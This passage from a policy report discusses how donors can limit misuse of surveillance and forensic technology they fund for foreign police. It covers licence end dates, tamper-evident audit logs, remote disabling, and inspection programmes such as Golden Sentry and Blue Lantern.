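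Serbia's Cellebrite licences had end dates, but the ministry bought the newest ones from a local reseller. End dates would protect people only if the donor's terms bound the maker and its resellers, including for purchases the recipient later funds itself.

Recipients can also reduce their dependence on a supplier by buying a permanent licence, as Georgia did in October 2024 for its Russian face recognition software. Old systems may keep working without the maker's support, as Ecuador's ECU 911 has.

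### Audit logs

An audit log records who searched, when, for whom and the stated reason. An ordinary log is easy to edit, so designers can chain the entries together. The software computes a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the code before it. Changing or deleting an old entry then alters every later code. If the police send the latest code to an outside body each day, that body can later detect tampering without holding the names of the people searched for. This answers the fair objection that a foreign donor should not receive a list of a country's suspects.

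Logging searches deters misuse only if someone reviews the logs. The American biometric partnerships already log searches almost continuously, but an officer can still enter a false reason for a search. Uganda's identity authority says it logs searches too, yet an officer there admitted looking up friends.

### Remote disabling

A supplier that hosts a service on its own servers can switch it off, as Microsoft did. It can also build a similar control into equipment on the customer's premises, for example by making the equipment check for permission every few days.

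Shutting a system down remotely is the fastest sanction, but recipients have good reasons to refuse it. Few governments want a foreign company or its government to be able to shut down their police systems in a crisis, and an attacker who broke into the control channel could do the same. Switching off a forensic laboratory also harms people whom its evidence might clear. Blocking new searches for one department while leaving old case files readable would avoid some of that damage.

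Microsoft and Cellebrite both acted only after outsiders had exposed the misuse, so neither case shows that a supplier will look for misuse by a profitable customer on its own.

### Independent inspection

Under Golden Sentry, the main American programme for checking donated and government-sold equipment, officials visit storage sites and compare serial numbers. They do a full inventory of the most sensitive items every year, but for other equipment they need to observe only one item or group of items each quarter. Defense officials told GAO that the programme is not meant to verify how recipients use equipment. GAO recommended in 2022 that the Defense Department evaluate this gap, and in December 2025 officials were still arranging a study.

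These checks do find some problems. One official noticed markings on vehicles which suggested that the recipient had given them to an unauthorised unit. A separate State Department programme, Blue Lantern, checks buyers of commercially exported defence goods, mostly to find goods that have gone to the wrong people. Just under a third of the cases it closed in the 2025 fiscal year were unfavourable, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary by the American trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

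An inspector of surveillance software would need access to the watchlist, the search log and the case files. The inspector could pick 50 searches at random, without warning, and ask the police for the warrant or crime report behind each one. Serbia's data protection commissioner, by contrast, could inspect only what the ministry showed him. Random samples from a tamper-evident log would make it harder to hide a program or a search, provided every copy of the software writes to that log. The donor could require such inspections before paying for each new year of the licence, and publish how many searches had no case file, without naming anyone.
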